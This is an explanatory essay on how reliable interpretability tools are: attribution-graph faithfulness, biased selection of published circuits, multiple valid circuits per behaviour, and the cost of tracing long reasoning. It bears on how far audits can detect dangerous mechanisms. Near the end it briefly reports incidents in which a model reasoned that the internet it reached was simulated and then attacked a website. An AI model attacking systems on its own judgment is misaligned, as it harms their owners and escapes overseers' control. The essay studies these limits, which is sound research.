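Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanistic faithfulness of their graphs in two ways, and both show that graphs are useful but far from exact.

In one test, the influence shown in a graph had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, the graph would put two effects in the right order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used absolute values, so it does not show whether the graph distinguishes a feature that promotes another from one that suppresses it.

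In the other test, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Even with the best possible rescaling, the replacement model's response would leave about 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the squared size of the real response unexplained. The mismatch grew over later layers, gradually in direction and very quickly in size.

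Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on direction. A transcoder can therefore get better at copying a model's activations without getting better at copying how the model computes them. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to train dictionaries for mechanistic faithfulness directly, but had not done so.

An arrow between features in neighbouring layers of a graph is a reasonable guess about the original model. A chain of five arrows is much less certain unless someone has tested its later steps. Steering experiments can succeed even when the details of a chain are wrong, because they usually change whole groups of features and check only whether other groups become stronger or weaker. Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output, such as Haiku answering "Sacramento" after the swap.

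### The prompts that worked

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this figure is rough because "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. The published cases come from the successes, and the team calls them a biased sample. The carrot couplet therefore shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does so.

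The failures also follow a pattern. Prompts where the important computation happens in attention, or where errors dominate, are likely to drop out of the published cases, so those cases probably make models look more like collections of readable features than they are. Ameisen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by calculating their graph scores on 260 randomly chosen prompts, excluding very easy predictions. But these scores measure how much influence runs through features, not whether anyone learned something from the graph. Automatic labelling can make the selection more severe. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs and reported two, which shows that labelling makes interesting graphs easier to find, but not that such graphs are common.

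Selection matters most when an auditor finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that the audit would detect it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still 7.7%:

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077

Nobody knows the detection rate for audits, and the one-quarter success rate on prompts does not measure it. But Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that finding no problems using their methods would be only very modest evidence of safety.

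### Several circuits for one answer

More than one explanation of the same network can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or by testing separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

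The team tested two candidate algorithms on this network. For both, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Each algorithm also fitted several different sets of neurons. When the researchers started from circuits instead, they found many that computed XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Any explanation that helps predict or control a model is enough for someone who wants only that, but finding out what the model is really doing requires stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. The XOR network is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. A language model can receive far more, which gives researchers more chances to find one where two explanations predict different things, but a larger network also has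 many more circuits to choose from.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text for a fixed task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. If that is typical, it matters fairly little which circuit an analyst picks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst could defend, and reports that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

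Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the intermediate step, and the probability of "Scar" was 24%, compared with 91% after removing 18 random neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each of a set of similar questions in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then replaced the activations of every possible combination of them (4,096 in all) with those from the first step of the question. The study did not test Goodfire's neurons.

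Four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba" to "Scar". For 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group of neurons worked in Qwen3-1.7B, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B.

These subsets may all belong to one mechanism. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects are roughly additive. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead of "Scar" by 0.6. If the lead is 3.5, any six neurons can reverse it, so the group contains two separate sets that can each do so. If the lead is 4, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. In both cases, there is only one mechanism with many small contributors. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff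 after seeing some of the results.

Another of Yavuz's experiments is more worrying. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capitals by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed these neurons, but they seemed to contain nothing specific to the question. A comparison with random neurons can't distinguish them from neurons that hold information about capitals, so researchers should also try activations from similar prompts.

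### From one token to a long task

Attribution graphs explain one token at a time. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. Current models write thousands of words of reasoning. In one of the 2026 incidents, a research model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real. At two hours per token, tracing all of them would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

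Automatic labels reduce the work, but the graphs grow with the length of the prompt. With 100 active features per token, a prompt of 10 tokens has 1,000 features and about 500,000 pairs of them. A text of 50,000 tokens has 5 million features and about 12.5 trillion pairs. Ameisen and colleagues handle longer prompts by starting at the output and expanding only the most influential nodes, counting the rest as errors. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature often stays active over many neighbouring tokens with similar connections, so it may be possible to merge some of these nodes.

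Even with a perfect graph for every token, a decision that builds up over a long text would be hard to explain, because each graph takes the preceding text as given and there is no single token at which to trace the decision. Suppose a model writes that a website is probably simulated and attacks it 5,000 tokens later. The graph for the attack might lead back to the word "simulated" and stop there, because the word is now part of the input. Explaining why the model wrote that word requires another graph, which may lead to an earlier sentence, and so on.

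Researchers therefore need a way to choose which tokens to trace. The investigators of the Mythos 5 incident edited the transcript and reran it many times to see which changes stopped the attack. This can narrow a long transcript to a few passages worth tracing, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the model. Tracing those passages would still require understanding how the model uses text from far back, and Luger and colleagues note that attention heads that often attend over long distances have received less study.
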